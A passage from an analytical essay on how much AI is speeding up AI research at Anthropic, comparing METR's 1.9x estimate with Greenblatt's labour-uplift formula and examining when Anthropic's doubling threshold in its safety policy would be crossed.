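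METR says its estimate may be too high if the index favours tasks that are easy to check, or if unusually slow progress at Anthropic from 2023 to 2025 made the recent year look fast. The estimate may be too low if the latest increases in some growth rates continue, if agents take over more research, or if the index misses gains in real-world usefulness.

### Comparing the 1.9x with the formula

Under Greenblatt's formula, the 12x that staff reported in October would make algorithmic progress 3.9 times as fast. This is about twice the measured 1.9x and well above its interval. The gap shrinks if algorithms supply only part of overall progress. The table below uses two values for that share, Greenblatt's two-thirds and the one-half that *AI 2027* assumes.

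| Share of progress from algorithms | Overall pace at 2.83x labour | Overall pace at 12x labour | Labour uplift that would give 1.9x |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.8x | 3.9x | 3.2x |
| Two-thirds | 1.5x | 2.9x | 4.7x |
| Half | 1.4x | 2.5x | 6.5x |

If labour and compute are complements with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, 12 times as much labour makes algorithmic progress only about twice as fast. The measured pace is therefore compatible with either a large uplift among researchers who are short of compute or a much smaller uplift among researchers who have plenty.

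The comparison also mixes time periods, since the 12x describes one month and the 1.9x covers a year. Suppose the uplift in the year's four quarters was 2x, 4x, 6x and 12x, which roughly follows what staff reported as models improved. With algorithms supplying two-thirds of progress, the overall pace would have been 1.3x, 1.8x, 2.1x and 2.9x, averaging 2.0x. The self-reports, taken at face value, would then nearly match the benchmarks.

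That match does not confirm the self-reports, because it depends on using the highest available figure for each period, attributing the whole acceleration to AI, and ignoring the delay between a better research tool and a better model. But lower estimates of uplift explain too little of the acceleration. *My picture of the present in AI*, written before Anthropic announced Mythos, estimated that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.4 times as fast at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times by the time of writing. Greenblatt's 1.55x for all work gives an overall pace of only 1.2x. He had expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to thezvi. If METR's doubling is right and AI caused most of it, either staff gained more than these estimates suggest, or AI helps research in ways that a formula based on working speed leaves out, such as choosing better experiments.

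### Anthropic's doubling threshold

Safety policies need a company-wide figure because the danger they address is that models gain risky abilities faster than people can prepare for them. METR gives this as the reason for its assessment. How much a 4x researcher uplift adds to that risk depends heavily on computing power. A threshold for the pace of progress also meets METR's (2026) objection to Anthropic's February risk report, because a large speedup would count even if people still did some of the work.

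Anthropic's threshold is a doubling caused by AI. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR reviewed both the public report and a private version, and published its review on the same day as its assessment. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote after reading the assessment and Anthropic's policy that Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold already. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would state where it stands against that policy in its own analysis.

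The published figures do not show whether AI's contribution has passed the threshold. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it alone would account for a pace of about 1.7x out of the 1.9x, which is below the threshold. The same calculation at the ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4x and 2.4x. An average over a year also understates the latest pace if progress is still accelerating. If the pace had risen steadily from 1x in October 2025 to 2.8x in October 2026, the average would be 1.9x, but AI's contribution would have passed the threshold months before October 2026.

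A company that waits for a clear result will therefore learn of a doubling late. Researchers do the work behind a new model months before it is benchmarked, using weaker AI tools than the company has by then. In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic used this delay to argue that even if AI had caused the model's unusually large improvement, earlier models would be responsible, not the one under assessment. Greenblatt thought this reasoning was backwards, because if less capable models had already sped up research a great deal, a more capable one should speed it up more.

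A threshold based only on the overall pace of progress can also miss a growing dependence on AI. Suppose a company can't buy more computers, so its training runs stop growing, while AI makes its algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast. With Greenblatt's weights, the overall pace is 2/3 × 1.5 + 1/3 × 0 = 1, the same as before, although agents might by then be doing most of the research. If the company later bought more computers and its training runs grew at their old rate again, the pace would rise to 1.33x without any improvement in the agents.
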